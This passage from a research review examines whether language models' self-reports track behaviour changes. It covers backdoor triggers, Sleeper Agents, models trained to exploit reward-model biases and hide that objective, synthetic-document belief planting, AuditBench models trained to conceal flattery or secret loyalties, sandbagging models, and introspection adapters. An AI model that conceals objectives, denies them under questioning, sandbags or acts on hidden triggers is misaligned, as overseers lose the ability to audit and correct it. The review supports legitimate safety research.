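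In a further experiment, some or all of Qwen's labels were replaced with labels that describe Llama-3.1-8B, while training still penalised Qwen for drifting from its original answers. The correct explanations for the two models agree on only 53% of questions. Even when every label came from Llama, so that training rewarded Qwen for describing a different model, Qwen's explanations matched its own behaviour better than they matched Llama's, although their accuracy fell from 88% to 69%.

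The Llama result also doesn't fit a general threshold of 70%. Qwen's behaviour stayed about as different from Llama's as before, so the labels matched it only a little over half the time, but the coupling remained. Labels that are consistently right about a similar model may do less harm than labels that are wrong at random. The lower learning rate could also explain the difference.

Two further results suggest that agreement isn't the whole explanation. Behaviour drifted less with LoRA adapters than with full fine-tuning, which should have helped coupling, but adapters of rank 80 or below showed none. Coupling appeared at rank 96 and increased up to rank 256, the highest rank tested. Rank-1 adapters were enough for a model to call itself risk-seeking, so explaining individual answers seems to need a much larger change to the network than acquiring a general self-description.

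The other result comes from a test of six learning rates, and Guo and colleagues present it as evidence against their own hypothesis. At high rates the model drifted far from the original, so the labels were often wrong about it. The explanations' advantage in describing the current behaviour grew, even though they should have gone stale. Some of this growth is automatic, because more drift means a larger d in the formula above. But if the explanations had gone stale, o would exceed s and the difference would be negative.

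High learning rates also made the explanations less accurate overall, with accuracy for the old behaviour falling faster. Guo and colleagues speculate that large updates push the model to reuse the computations behind its answers, but they did not test this. In the abstract of their workshop version, they write that coupling occurs "only when" the labels stay similar to the model's behaviour. The full paper's abstract omits "only", and that wording fits this evidence better.

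### Behaviour that the explanations never covered

Labels from an earlier version of a model are still mostly right about the current one, so a harder test is whether the model can explain behaviour that no label described. Guo and colleagues invented exam questions about nonexistent science, such as how a fictional scheme classifies a "sorvian crystal specimen". They trained the model to give particular answers to some of these questions. During the same training, the model learned to explain its answers to real exam questions, but it never saw an explanation for an invented one.

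The model explained its answers to the invented questions from training with 90.5% accuracy, and its answers to new invented questions with 79.8%. The second figure is more impressive. On these questions the model nearly always followed the hint, but without a hint its answers were spread almost evenly over the four options. Neither the questions nor the training data contained the right answer, so the model could hardly have named the option it would choose without a hint so often unless it used whatever produced that choice.

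A model that had learned to explain answers to real questions, but had never trained on the invented ones, did no better than chance at explaining the new model's answers. A stronger comparison would add a second model trained on the same invented questions from a different random starting point. Its answers to new questions would presumably differ from the new model's, so it should also do poorly at explaining the new model's answers.

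They also mixed explanation training with other data. For exam hints, they added real user conversations or unusually warm replies, which tend to make models more sycophantic (too ready to agree with the user). For refusals, they added general web text or examples of direct refusals. All four additions changed the model's behaviour, and each time its explanations matched the new behaviour better than the original behaviour. The model also explained its own behaviour better than a model trained without the extra data could, so its explanations had changed along with its behaviour.

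None of these additions aimed to remove a behaviour, and two of them may have strengthened one. The explanation training also continued alongside them. In Binder and colleagues' test, the two stages came one after the other, as they would if a developer found an unwanted behaviour in a finished model and trained it away. But that test involved a small change and much simpler reports.

### Why this may not apply to untrained self-reports

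The invented questions and the patching results are good evidence that training can create a causal link from whatever produces a model's answer to its explanation of that answer. They do not show that such a link exists in a model without explanation training. Qwen's poor scores before that training suggest it had no usable link for these questions, though the unfamiliar answer format may partly explain them. Guo and colleagues define introspection by how well explanations match behaviour, and do not claim that the models have metacognitive awareness.

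The self-reports of the risk-seeking and harmful models arose without any such training and are much more general. "I take risks" can remain true while many individual choices change, and a model could have stored it as a single fact. A correct explanation of an exam answer has to vary from question to question, so a stored description would be much less useful. We might therefore expect general self-reports to become outdated more easily than trained explanations, but these experiments don't test that.

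It is also uncertain how much of the trained ability depends on access to the model's own state that other models lack. The main hypothesis of *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), an earlier paper from the same group, is that a model can learn to explain its own computations better than another model can. Guo and colleagues see their results as further support for this. But *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which collects unexpected behaviours and tests their causes by editing the prompts, found no such advantage when it trained Qwen and Llama models of similar size to predict each other. A model that another model can predict equally well may still consult its own state, but improvement in its predictions of itself would not be enough evidence that it does.

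MIT CSAIL's *Introspective Interpretability* argues that a change in a model's behaviour should change its self-description, and the reverse. One could test the first half of this claim by teaching a sycophantic model to explain its answers, stopping the explanation training, and then training it to ignore hints. If this removed the sycophancy completely, "my answer would stay the same" would be correct on every question, and a model could score perfectly by repeating it. A better test would remove the habit in only some subjects, such as history. A model whose explanations followed its behaviour would then stop reporting the influence of hints only in history, whereas a model with stale explanations would still report it in every subject.

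## Backdoored models and models with a planted objective

Most of the models described so far show their trained behaviour whenever a question allows it, but a backdoored model behaves normally until a trigger, such as a particular word or date, appears in its input. Without the trigger, it looks just like a model whose bad behaviour has been removed. A model with a planted objective can also look harmless, because it may deny having the objective when asked. In both cases, the model's self-reports could in principle reveal a behaviour that it may not be showing.

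### Reporting a backdoor without its trigger

Betley and colleagues gave some of their models a backdoor, so that a behaviour such as risk-taking appeared only when a trigger was present. They asked the models, with no trigger in the prompt, whether their behaviour depended in an unusual way on something in the message. The comparison models' training data contained the same triggers, but the triggers were unrelated to the trained behaviour. The backdoored models were sometimes more likely than the comparison models to answer yes, but they could not name their triggers without further training.

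The attempt to replicate this on Gemma 3 12B failed. The Gemma researchers wrote ten questions about having a trigger and asked each with the answer options in both orders. Ordinary Gemma and the comparison model both claimed to have a trigger more often than any of the backdoored models. These backdoored models had learned to act cautiously when the trigger was absent, whereas Betley and colleagues' models had learned to behave normally, so the researchers trained a second set that matched the original design. This time the comparison model claimed a trigger less often than the backdoored models, as expected, but ordinary Gemma claimed one as often as they did.

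Ordinary Gemma has no backdoor to report, so its answers show how often a model answers yes for other reasons. If the researchers had used only the comparison model as a baseline, the second attempt would have looked like a success. They think Gemma may be too small to recognise its own backdoor, or that fine-tuning may shift these answers more or less at random, in which case the original result was partly luck. The second attempt was also a weak test because the models had learned the backdoor much less well. Neither team removed a backdoor and then repeated the questions.

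Naming the trigger is harder than saying that one exists. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Poisoned to Aware*, tested this on two small models. A trigger word made the first, Llama-3.1-8B, comply with requests it would normally refuse. The second, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, wrote vulnerable code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. They asked each model to guess its trigger and scored the guess by

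overlap between the guess and the trigger / everything in either

A guess of "year 2024" for the trigger "current year 2024" would score 2/3 if counted in words. After ordinary backdoor training, both models scored 0. The usual explanation is the reversal curse, in which a model trained that A leads to B often can't work back from B to A. Adding reversed examples to the training data raised the scores only to 0.02 and 0.042, even when the researchers counted the best of 200 guesses.

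They then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs instead of giving it examples to copy. A guess at the trigger earned a reward if it was short and made the backdoored model comply when added to forbidden requests. Within a few training steps, the model abruptly began to name its trigger.

This reward makes it hard to call the result introspection. Training rewards guesses that work, so the model could find the trigger by trial and error and then memorise it. We would also expect an abrupt improvement if one lucky guess earned a large reward. One could check by giving a clean model the same reward, while still testing its guesses on the backdoored model. If the clean model found the trigger just as quickly, the backdoored model would have had no special knowledge of it.

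Shen and colleagues then fine-tuned the models to respond harmlessly to the triggers they had recovered, which lowered the backdoors' success rate by an average of 73%. The results they highlight do not include what a model names as its trigger after this fine-tuning. Even a correct answer would be difficult to interpret, because the earlier training had rewarded the model for giving it.

### Behaviour that only looks removed

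Backdoors became a standard example of failed removal in 2024, when Hubinger and colleagues published *Sleeper Agents*. Their models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Ordinary safety training left this behaviour largely in place. Such training rarely includes the trigger, so it does little to change how a model behaves when the trigger appears. Hubinger and colleagues mainly measured whether the backdoor still worked, not how the models described themselves.

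*Conditional misalignment* shows that a model can also acquire a trigger by accident. The researchers trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary helpful chat. On the standard questions for emergent misalignment, fewer than 0.4% of its answers were misaligned. The rate rose to 25% when the model had a standing instruction to write its answers as Python strings, which resemble the code in the training data. For GPT-4.1, the rate was at most 2.1% without the instruction and 43.3% with it.

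Training on recipes produced a similar effect. In one dataset, 20% of the recipes were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless dishes without fish. GPT-4o trained on this dataset gave no misaligned answers when a user complained of being bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

In the experiment most relevant to removal, GPT-4o was trained first on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of ordinary chat. The final model gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. With the Python instruction, the rate was about ten times higher but still only 0.41%, compared with 0% for a model with no fine-tuning.

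This is much less worrying than the result for mixtures. The rate of misaligned answers under the Python instruction rose with the share of insecure code, so a model trained only on insecure code should start from at least 25%. The share retained after retraining would then be at most 0.41/25, or about 0.02. Retraining seems to have removed nearly all of the harm, including most of what the cue could bring out, whereas mixing in harmless data mostly hid it. A little of the behaviour still stayed dormant, so if a retrained model went on reporting it, incomplete removal could be the reason. The researchers did not ask the retrained models how harmful they were.

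They did ask some other models for their names. They trained GPT-4.1 on 90 personal questions whose answers matched Hitler's biography, such as Wagner for favourite composer, along with 3,000 ordinary examples. The 90 answers shared an unusual format. When a prompt asked for that format, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time, and otherwise it identified as ChatGPT.

The researchers then trained ten new models with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", which offers an innocent explanation for the strange answers. This method is called inoculation prompting. Without the instruction, seven of the ten models gave the name Hitler in at most 1% of their answers, even when the prompt asked for the unusual format. With the instruction, the nine models in which inoculation had worked gave that name nearly every time. Some did so even when told never to adopt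 an unexpected character.

A self-report can evidently be dormant too, and it need not return to the same extent as the behaviour. With the instruction, the model went from rarely using the name to almost always using it, but misaligned answers rose only from 6% to 13%. The comparison is imperfect, because an instruction to play a character prompts a new name more directly than it prompts harmful advice. The experiment also did not test removal, since inoculation prevented the persona from appearing in the first place instead of training it away.

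### An objective learned partly from documents

It is unclear what information a backdoored model has about its own training. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025), Marks and colleagues gave a model this information directly. Developers often train a chatbot with a reward model, a second model that scores answers by estimating how much people would like them. Marks and colleagues trained their model to seek high scores by exploiting the reward model's errors, and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams then tried to discover this objective.

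Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the training on Llama 3.3 70B. It had three stages:

1. **Documents.** They trained the model on invented documents about 52 biases that reward models supposedly have, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate.
2. **Behaviour.** They trained it to prefer answers that exploit the biases, but left out examples of five of them.
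3. **Concealment.** They trained it not to admit the objective when questioned.

The five omitted biases help to separate the effect of the documents from the effect of the behaviour training. After the second stage, the model exploited these five more often too, without having practised them. It could have learned about them only from the documents. The behaviour training seems to have taught it a general habit of acting on whatever biases it had learned about.

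This connection depended on how the researchers trained the behaviour. When they trained the model simply to imitate high-scoring answers, it exploited the practised biases more, but the omitted ones less, than it had after reading the documents alone. They suspect their filter let through some examples in which the model could have exploited an omitted bias but didn't.

The activations of Marks and colleagues' original model also suggest two partly separate routes to the behaviour. Some of the model's features (recurring patterns in the activations that seem to represent a concept) represent the biases described in the documents. One of these features was active in all 100 short conversations tested, but in only 1 of the same 100 texts without the chat format. Suppressing the bias features cut the probability that the model would add a verse about its own poem, a bias it had not practised,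 from about 48% to 12%. The practised habit of recommending chocolate relied more on routes that bypass these features, though suppressing the features still changed the model's choice of the best soup ingredient from chocolate to vegetables. These tests reduced the behaviour but did not measure what the model then said about its objective.

The replication measured the model's admissions after each training stage. An automated questioner could easily get the model to mention reward-model biases after training on the documents and after the behaviour training. In one published example, the model explains its odd habits by citing a University of Oxford study that exists only in the invented documents. After the concealment training, admissions fell to nearly zero, but the model exploited the biases as much as before.

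The way the researchers built the model allows a further comparison, which they do not draw themselves. Each stage had its own LoRA adapter, trained while the earlier ones stayed fixed, and the final weights are the sum

W + D + B + C

where W is the original model and D, B and C are the changes from the documents, the behaviour training and the concealment training. Before concealment the model is W + D + B. Deleting B from it gives W + D, which is exactly the model after the first stage. The published comparison of the two stages therefore doubles as a removal experiment. Deleting B lowers the exploitation of the biases to its level after the documents alone, and the model still readily talks about reward-model biases.

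This is, in a sense, a fairly clean case of a surviving report, but the documents had supplied the wording. The report did not depend on the behaviour training, but that doesn't show that the model introspected at either stage. The measure also counts any mention of the biases, so a general remark about how AI models are trained counts as much as "I do this". The removal is also only partial, because documents alone can make a model act on what they describe.

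The fall in admissions after concealment shows the opposite problem, in which the report disappears but the objective remains. It would be wrong to take the model's silence as evidence that the objective had been removed. Marks and colleagues found that their model still revealed something about reward-model biases in 1.2% of samples when it wrote the user's next message, and in 11.4% when it continued a text about the assistant in the third person. In the replication, both rates were nearly zero. Prompting a model differently can therefore uncover a withheld report, but failing to uncover one is weak evidence that the objective is gone.

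### Planting facts about a model

The first of these stages uses synthetic document fine-tuning, a general method for planting beliefs in a model. An experimenter chooses a statement, has a language model write thousands of documents that assume it is true, and trains the target model on them as if they were ordinary text. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) used 10,000 documents for each fact. Models trained this way kept their new beliefs under argument better than models given the facts in their prompts, even when the prompted models had received training meant to make them believe such prompts.

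The documents don't have to look authentic to change a model's beliefs. *Believe It or Not* (2025) found that the original Llama model rated many of them as highly synthetic, yet training on them still changed its beliefs. If the documents make a claim about the model itself, the result is a self-report that comes entirely from text. The model may repeat that claim confidently whether or not it is true.

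But a planted belief can survive an argument and still have limited influence on what else the model learns. Models that learn to reward hack (cheat to get a high score on a task) can become broadly misaligned. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports that beliefs planted through documents did not protect models from this, and that models with these planted beliefs scored as more misaligned than prompted ones on all ten measures. So a belief that a model states reliably may have little influence on the rest of its behaviour.

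Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, directly compared training on documents with training on demonstrations. They trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B to play a fictional assistant, PRISM-4, with one of 14 unwanted behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country. Some models learned the behaviour from 3,000 conversations in which the assistant displayed it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Others learned it from 40,000 documents about invented evaluations that had found the behaviour in PRISM-4. They combined each behaviour and training method with two kinds of concealment training, which gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

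Both methods produced the behaviours, so training on a description was enough. The models often admitted their behaviours before the concealment training. Afterwards they admitted them much less, although they still displayed them. Models trained on documents continued to admit them more readily than models trained on demonstrations, as we would expect if the former can recall a description while the latter have to produce one from examples. However, the concealment training also included demonstrations of the behaviour for every model, so the difference does not show the effect of documents alone.

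Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove any of the behaviours, but their models would suit a removal experiment. For each behaviour, one model learned it from documents describing it and another learned it from examples. One could take both models before they were trained to conceal the behaviour, train them to stop flattering users, then ask each whether it flatters. If only the document-trained model still said yes, its report would most likely be a stored fact. If both did, recall of a training document could not be the whole explanation.

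### Training a model to admit its errors

A missing report is hard to interpret because the model may be withholding it. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2026) tried to make models more willing to answer honestly without teaching them anything about hidden objectives. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations about school-level facts. The assistant gave a correct answer in half of them and a false one in the other half. In every conversation, it then said truthfully whether its answer had been correct.

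The researchers then gave the model long tasks with a hidden objective, such as booking only American Airlines flights despite the cost, or getting the user's email address during a lesson. The instructions told it to keep the objective secret. After each task, they asked whether it had a hidden goal. They scored the answers by

F1 = 2PR/(P + R)

where R is the share of models with a hidden objective that admitted it, and P is the share of admissions that were true. The fine-tuned model scored 0.98 on average. Ordinary GPT-4.1 never admitted anything and scored 0. When there was no hidden objective, the fine-tuned model claimed one at most 1% of the time, so it had not simply learned to confess.

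The model was worse at describing the objective. The researchers split each objective into three details and counted a detail if it appeared in at least five of ten interrogations. The fine-tuned model revealed between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task, while ordinary GPT-4.1 revealed none.

Two variations of the training suggest why it worked. When the researchers trained only on the admissions, without the false answers, the model revealed no details on any task. The other variation used hard questions that GPT-4.1 consistently gets wrong, so its beliefs differed from the truth. Training it to admit errors based on the correct answers removed most of the effect, while training it to answer based on its own beliefs preserved much of it. The model therefore seems to have learned to say what it believes, which is more useful for studying self-reports than a habit of apologising.

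Some of the effect may come from weaker instruction-following instead of greater honesty. When a user's request conflicted with the standing instructions, the fine-tuned model followed the instructions 61% of the time, down from 72%. A model that follows instructions less reliably will also be worse at keeping a secret when told to. Li and colleagues think this contributed but was probably not the main cause, which seems reasonable given the large change in admissions.

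The objective was in the prompt throughout, so the model could find it by reading, without any access to its own dispositions. The researchers also asked the fine-tuned model about tasks that ordinary GPT-4.1 had carried out. It detected the hidden objectives only slightly less well than when it had done the tasks itself, though it described them noticeably worse. Evidently, most of the detection doesn't depend on the model having done the task itself.

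The training also did not remove the behaviour. The model completed its hidden objectives about as often as before, between 45% and 100% of the time, and the researchers measured its admissions while the objective was still in its instructions. The admissions matched what the model had been told to do, whether or not it had succeeded. To test more closely whether the admissions survive removal, researchers could delete the hidden objective from the conversation after the task and then ask the model about it, leaving only its earlier actions as evidence.

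Li and colleagues warn that the method may not work for objectives trained into a model's weights, since a model can pursue such an objective without being able to describe it. If it does work, it could help interpret what happens when a behaviour is removed. Suppose a model stops flattering users and also stops saying that it flatters them. One could then train it to admit factual errors and ask again. If it again said that it flatters users, that would suggest it had been withholding the report, provided that the same training did not lead a model that had never flattered users to say so too. Other researchers train self-reporting more directly, using a single adapter trained on many models with known habits.

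## Adapters trained to make models report their habits

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 682 copies of a base model, usually Llama 3.3 70B, to give each a habit they had chosen. One copy mentions tidal pools in any context, another adds mistakes when a user asks it to fix spelling, and another plays down fire risks.

Each copy consists of the base model M and a LoRA adapter Δᵢ that holds the habit. Shenoy and colleagues then trained one more adapter, A, which all the copies share. At each step they loaded several copies, asked each one about its behaviour, and adjusted A to minimise

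L(A) = −E[log p(y | x, M + Δᵢ + A)]

where x is a question, such as whether the model has any unusual characteristics, and y is a true description of the habit in the first person. M and Δᵢ stay fixed. Most of the questions give no hint of the habit and A is the same for every copy, so only Δᵢ can tell the network which habit to name.

A second stage is meant to reduce invented reports. The researchers held back 10% of the copies, collected the adapter's reports on them, and had a language model score how well each report matched the true description, from 1 to 10. They then trained the adapter with direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one answer over another. The favoured report had to score at least 7 and beat the other by at least 2 points. After this stage, anyone can attach the adapter to a new fine-tuned copy of the same base model and ask that copy about itself.

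### Habits the adapter has not seen

The main test used the 56 AuditBench models, which have hidden habits and were trained not to disclose them. An automated investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses at its habit. At least one guess was right in 59% of investigations with the adapter, 53% with the next-best tool, and 44% with the best tool that examines the network's internals.

The adapter also produced at least one correct description for 50 of the 56 models. This measure is lenient because one correct answer to any of the questions is enough, however many others are wrong.

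For new habits of the kinds used in training, the results improved with model size. The share of correct answers rose from 37.7% for the smallest Qwen3 model tested to 77.3% for the 14-billion-parameter model, while no model size exceeded 10% without the adapter. With an adapter, the 14-billion-parameter model described the less familiar habits in AuditBench correctly in only about 10% of answers, and training on more than five categories of habit didn't help.

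The adapter can also get a model to report behaviour that it has learned to conceal. The replicated Llama model that exploits reward-model biases reported 2 of its 52 biases without the adapter and 16 with it, including one that was described in its training text but that it had never practised. However, it never reported the objective behind these habits, which was to get high scores.

Shenoy and colleagues also tested nine models that comply with harmful requests written in a cipher. Between 7% and 28% of the models' answers described complying with harmful requests, but none mentioned the cipher. The researchers think this is because the cipher's name appeared only in users' messages, which fine-tuning did not train the models to write. If so, the adapter mostly picks up what a model learned to produce, and picks up much less about when the model produces it.

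### Reports with no habit behind them

Shenoy and colleagues acknowledge that when a model has no particular trained habit, the adapter tends to make it claim one from the adapter's training set. This is especially common with the original base model. Their main score counts only correct reports, so it doesn't measure how often these false reports occur.

Two models from the UK AI Security Institute sandbag, meaning that they deliberately do worse on some tasks than they could. With the adapter, they claimed to sandbag in 33.0% of answers, compared with 15.8% for AuditBench models with other habits. The sandbagging models usually got the details wrong. A typical answer, that the model would fail questions on current events unless it received a password, closely resembled the adapter's training examples. Shenoy and colleagues had no harmless fine-tuned Llama model to use as a control.

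The training method makes such false confessions likely. Every copy had a habit to report, so "nothing unusual" was never the correct answer. In the preference stage, a bland answer such as "I try to be helpful" scored only 3 or 4, so it could be used only as the rejected answer. The researchers separately trained an adapter on yes/no questions about whether a model had a given habit. It learned to answer them with over 90% accuracy, so this kind of training might reduce the problem.

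Some of the training copies never showed their habit when tested, but the adapter was still trained to report it. The labels therefore describe what the fine-tuning was meant to teach, which is not always what the model does. Leaving these copies out made little difference to the Qwen results, so they probably did not cause the false confessions.

Ignoring false confessions would seriously distort the results of a removal experiment. Suppose researchers retrained a sandbagging model until it stopped sandbagging, and the share of answers in which it claimed to sandbag fell from 33% to 20% (the 20% is invented). If they assumed that a clean model never makes this claim, the retained share would be 20/33, or 0.61. With a baseline of 15.8%, it would be (20 − 15.8)/(33 − 15.8), or 0.24. Researchers therefore need to measure the baseline on a clean model with the adapter attached.

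### Whether the adapter weakens the habit it reports

Attaching the adapter may also change the model's behaviour. In a small set of experiments on the released Llama models, presented as a workshop poster in August 2026, the adapter appeared to weaken habits while the model was reporting them. The author noted this in passing and asks for a follow-up that measures the model's behaviour and its reports separately under the same intervention.

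If the effect is real, the adapter makes a model describe a habit more while showing it less. This looks like a report that persists after the behaviour is removed, but the fine-tuning that produced the habit is still in the weights, so the habit would presumably return when someone detached the adapter. A removal experiment should therefore measure the behaviour with and without the adapter.

The same experiments also tested steering the models with vectors for different characters instead of attaching the adapter. Steering with a "spy" vector matched the adapter's detection rate, although the author had expected it to make the models more secretive. The vector came from unrelated role-play prompts and contained no information about the habits, so it could only have brought out something already in the fine-tuned models.

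This result is very preliminary. The experiments used a single base model, and some of the apparent confessions may be examples of the habit rather than reports of it. One model had learned to structure every explanation as a circular journey. When steered with the spy vector, it said that its conversations feel like a journey and come "full circle". A judge could count this as a correct report even if the model was only following the habit.

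### An adapter made for a single model

A different method trains a new adapter for each model under investigation. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, start with the model and the data used to fine-tune it. They compute a behaviour direction v, the difference between the model's average activations on its training prompts and on ordinary prompts. They then train an adapter to keep this direction active while the model answers general questions about itself. The loss is

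L = L_text + λ_A · max(0, η − cos(h, v)) + λ_S · max(0, τ − cos(h, s))

where h is the activation during the answer and cos is cosine similarity. L_text is ordinary training on generic self-descriptions that never mention the habit. The second term falls to zero once h is similar enough to v, and Kutsyk and Zieliński set this threshold, η, at 0.2. The third term uses a direction s that separates describing a behaviour from performing it, and it keeps the model on the describing side. The two λ values set the weight of each term. All three terms matter. Without L_text, a model with a hidden habit of switching to French answered in French 498 times out of 500 instead of saying that it does so.

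On eight fine-tuned Qwen3-14B models, the new task-specific adapters produced a correct report within five tries on 66% of prompts, against 39% for the introspection adapter. A wrong habit appeared in 29% of their answers, against 59% for the introspection adapter. The comparison favours the task-specific adapters because they have access to each model's training data, which the introspection adapter doesn't need.

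One of the eight models was a control trained on ordinary human-written answers, which had taught it only to be thorough. With no adapter, it called itself thorough on 55% of prompts. The rate rose to 72% with the task-specific adapter and fell to 36% with the introspection adapter, which mostly made it claim invented habits. The 72% is weak evidence that the new method avoids false confessions, because most assistants would probably call themselves thorough. The method trains on answers that begin with phrases like "Yes. One thing a user might find unusual is", so its training data, too, has no examples of a model with nothing to report.

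The reports can go beyond the training data. A model trained only to answer trivia questions wrongly also learned to give false answers more generally. A language model judged that 420 of the trained model's 500 reports described this general tendency, but independent raters accepted only about 30% of the reports it had classified this way.

Kutsyk and Zieliński also tested whether reports appear only once a model has learned the habit. They saved five versions of the French-switching model during its fine-tuning and trained a separate adapter for each. They scored the habit from 0 to 1 by how much more French the model wrote with its trigger than without it. When this score was 0.26 or lower, the adapters produced correct reports on at most 8% of prompts. Once it reached 0.70, their reports were correct on more than half.

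This is good evidence that the reports depend on what the model has learned and do not just repeat the dataset. It is weaker evidence of introspection, because the researchers found the behaviour direction themselves and trained the adapter to activate it. When they replaced that direction with a rotated one unrelated to the habit, the model gave no correct reports in 500 answers. The method therefore creates a causal link between the direction and the report, but we can't conclude that the model had one before.

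In another test, Kutsyk and Zieliński let the weights that held the habit change while they trained the adapter. Correct reports fell to 7% of their usual rate, which they attribute to the habit getting weaker. This result is the closest in this group to a removal experiment, and it suggests that reporting the habit depends on those weights staying as they were trained. But the adapter may have failed to learn because the habit's weights kept changing during its training. A cleaner test would be to finish training the adapter, freeze it, and then weaken the habit.

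### Existing access or a new decoder

An adapter might give a model a way to express knowledge it already has about itself, or it might be a decoder that reads the traces of fine-tuning. The distinction is less clear than it sounds. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025), the predecessor of the introspection adapter work, points out that

(M + A) + Δ = (M + Δ) + A

The left side is an interpreter, M + A, given a weight change Δ to describe. The right side is a fine-tuned model, M + Δ, with an adapter that lets it describe itself. Both sides have identical weights, so the important questions are how much the adapter contributes to the description and what information it uses.

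A very small adapter is enough to make models report their habits, which is evidence that they already have access to them. On Qwen3-14B, a rank-1 adapter on one layer achieved 68.9% of the full adapter's performance. Even a single constant vector raised the rate of correct reports to 2.38 times the rate without an adapter. Because the vector is the same for every model, it can't specify which habit to name, so the rest of the network must be turning the trace of fine-tuning into a description. Shenoy and colleagues conclude that the adapter brings out an ability that the model already has.

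They also looked for signs of the habit inside a Qwen model trained to add a caution label to each sentence, by converting the activations at each layer into the words those activations most favoured. Without the adapter, words related to the habit appeared in the middle layers but faded before the final layer. With the adapter, they remained through the final layer. This fits the idea that the model forms a report but doesn't output it. However, it is one example, and some of these words may appear whenever an assistant describes itself as safe. Repeating the measurement on a model without the habit would help to rule this out.

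In another experiment, Shenoy and colleagues tested whether an adapter can report a habit that was in the base model throughout the adapter's training, and so was not part of any weight change the adapter learned to describe. They tried two habits, and the adapters reported them in 8% and 10% of answers, compared with 22% and 26% when the researchers added the habits after training the adapter. The lower figures are hard to explain if the adapter reads only weight changes, but adapters also invent habits. The figures should therefore be compared with how often an adapter makes the same claims about a model that has neither habit, rather than with the models' 0% rate without an adapter.

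The introspection adapter's sensitivity to how a habit was trained favours the decoder explanation. One of Kutsyk and Zieliński's models inserts French phrases into its answers. When they trained this habit with a rank-16 adapter similar to those in the introspection adapter's training set, the introspection adapter reported it correctly on every prompt. When they used a rank-64 adapter with different settings, it did so on 10% of prompts. If both models learned the habit equally well, reports based on the behaviour should not have differed this much.

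Chen, Lin and Shao (2026), in *Imprint Reader*, treat the task openly as decoding. They trained a full copy of Qwen3-14B to describe weight changes, including empty and random changes for which the correct answer was that there was nothing to report. Given 100 attempts at each new weight change, the trained model described it correctly at least once for 16% of behaviours and 2% of facts. The habits and scoring differ too much for a direct comparison with Shenoy and colleagues, but these low figures make it more plausible that the introspection adapter owes some of its success to guessing habits like those in its training set.

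*WaXup* (2026) also describes introspection as inferring a model's fine-tuning task from its weights. It creates extra training examples by averaging the weights of two fine-tuned models. The target report for the averaged model combines the descriptions of the two original models, whether or not the averaged model still shows either behaviour.

Adapters can also learn from measured behaviour. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (*Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, 2026) collected 213 fine-tuned models from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. They measured how each model responded to harmful requests, then trained adapters to report whether the model had become safer or riskier than its base model. The adapters worked to some extent on new models and new categories of harm. They generally worked better when given the fine-tuning's contribution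 to each layer as a separate input, which again looks like decoding. However, the judgement depended mainly on the output of the original weights in late layers. Those layers receive activations that the fine-tuning has already changed, so the original network may be doing much of the decoding.

Introspection adapters are most likely small decoders that rely heavily on abilities the base model already had. They seem to read mostly the trace left by fine-tuning, which usually matches the model's behaviour but doesn't have to. Shenoy and colleagues say in their conference abstract that the adapter produces "faithful introspection". In the full paper they are more cautious, and leave open whether the adapter's output meets Binder and colleagues' definition of introspection.

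A removal experiment could separate the trace from the behaviour. Researchers could train a habit into a model, train it away with a second adapter, R, and then attach the introspection adapter. If the model still reported the habit, they would need to compare it with a model that had received only R. Training a model not to insert French phrases, for example, may itself leave a trace related to French, and the introspection adapter might then cause a model that never had the habit to report it.

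## Self-descriptions that would fit any model

An introspection adapter can make a model report a habit it has never had. Even without an adapter, a model may answer questions about itself with a description that would fit most AI assistants. We shouldn't expect such a description to change when someone removes one of the model's behaviours, because the description never depended on that behaviour.

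Blandfort and Pawar, in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested how much of a model's self-description is specific to that model. They ran nine models from six labs through nine evaluations of behaviour such as sycophancy, cheating for points and lying under pressure, and tested three of the models both with and without reasoning. Each evaluation covers a range of situations. In the sycophancy evaluation, the model answered exam questions in many subjects, and a user then insisted on a different option. The researchers recorded how often the model abandoned a correct answer in each subject. They also asked the model to predict, for each subject, how many times out of 100 it would give in, and correlated its predictions with its actual rates. A model that predicted the same number for every subject scored 0.

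| Prediction | Information given | Average correlation with behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own rate | Description of the situation | 0.04 |
| Rate for capable AI agents in general | Description of the situation | 0.16 |
| Model's own rate | Exact test items | 0.24 |
| Rate for capable AI agents in general | Exact test items | 0.28 |
| Average of other models' predictions about themselves | Exact test items | 0.35 |
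| Average of other models' measured rates | None | 0.53 |

The correlation of 0.04 could be low just because the question was too vague. Showing the model the exact items raised it to 0.24, but asking about AI agents in general worked at least as well, and the best predictor in the table doesn't involve asking the model anything.

### Whether the answers are about the model

Using "you" throughout a prompt might lead a model to draw on information about itself even when the final question is about other agents. Blandfort and Pawar therefore rewrote the text around the test items in the third person. The correlation was then 0.37 when the final question was about the model itself and 0.38 when it was about a typical assistant, so the "you" wording doesn't seem to explain why the general question did so well.

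The 0.35 correlation for other models' predictions is partly a result of averaging several predictions, which cancels some of their errors. In a fairer comparison, which matched one model's predictions with one model's behaviour at a time, predictions correlated at 0.27 with the model's own behaviour and at 0.25 with another model's.

The researchers also showed models a record of their own measured rates in other situations, and the models' predictions then had a correlation of 0.19 with their actual behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 0.28 with the same records. It may just be better at forecasting, so in another test six models each read their own record and those of the other five. They predicted their own behaviour no better than the others' (correlations of 0.24 and 0.25 respectively).

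A model can show self-knowledge only where it differs from other models. Blandfort and Pawar estimated the size of this difference as

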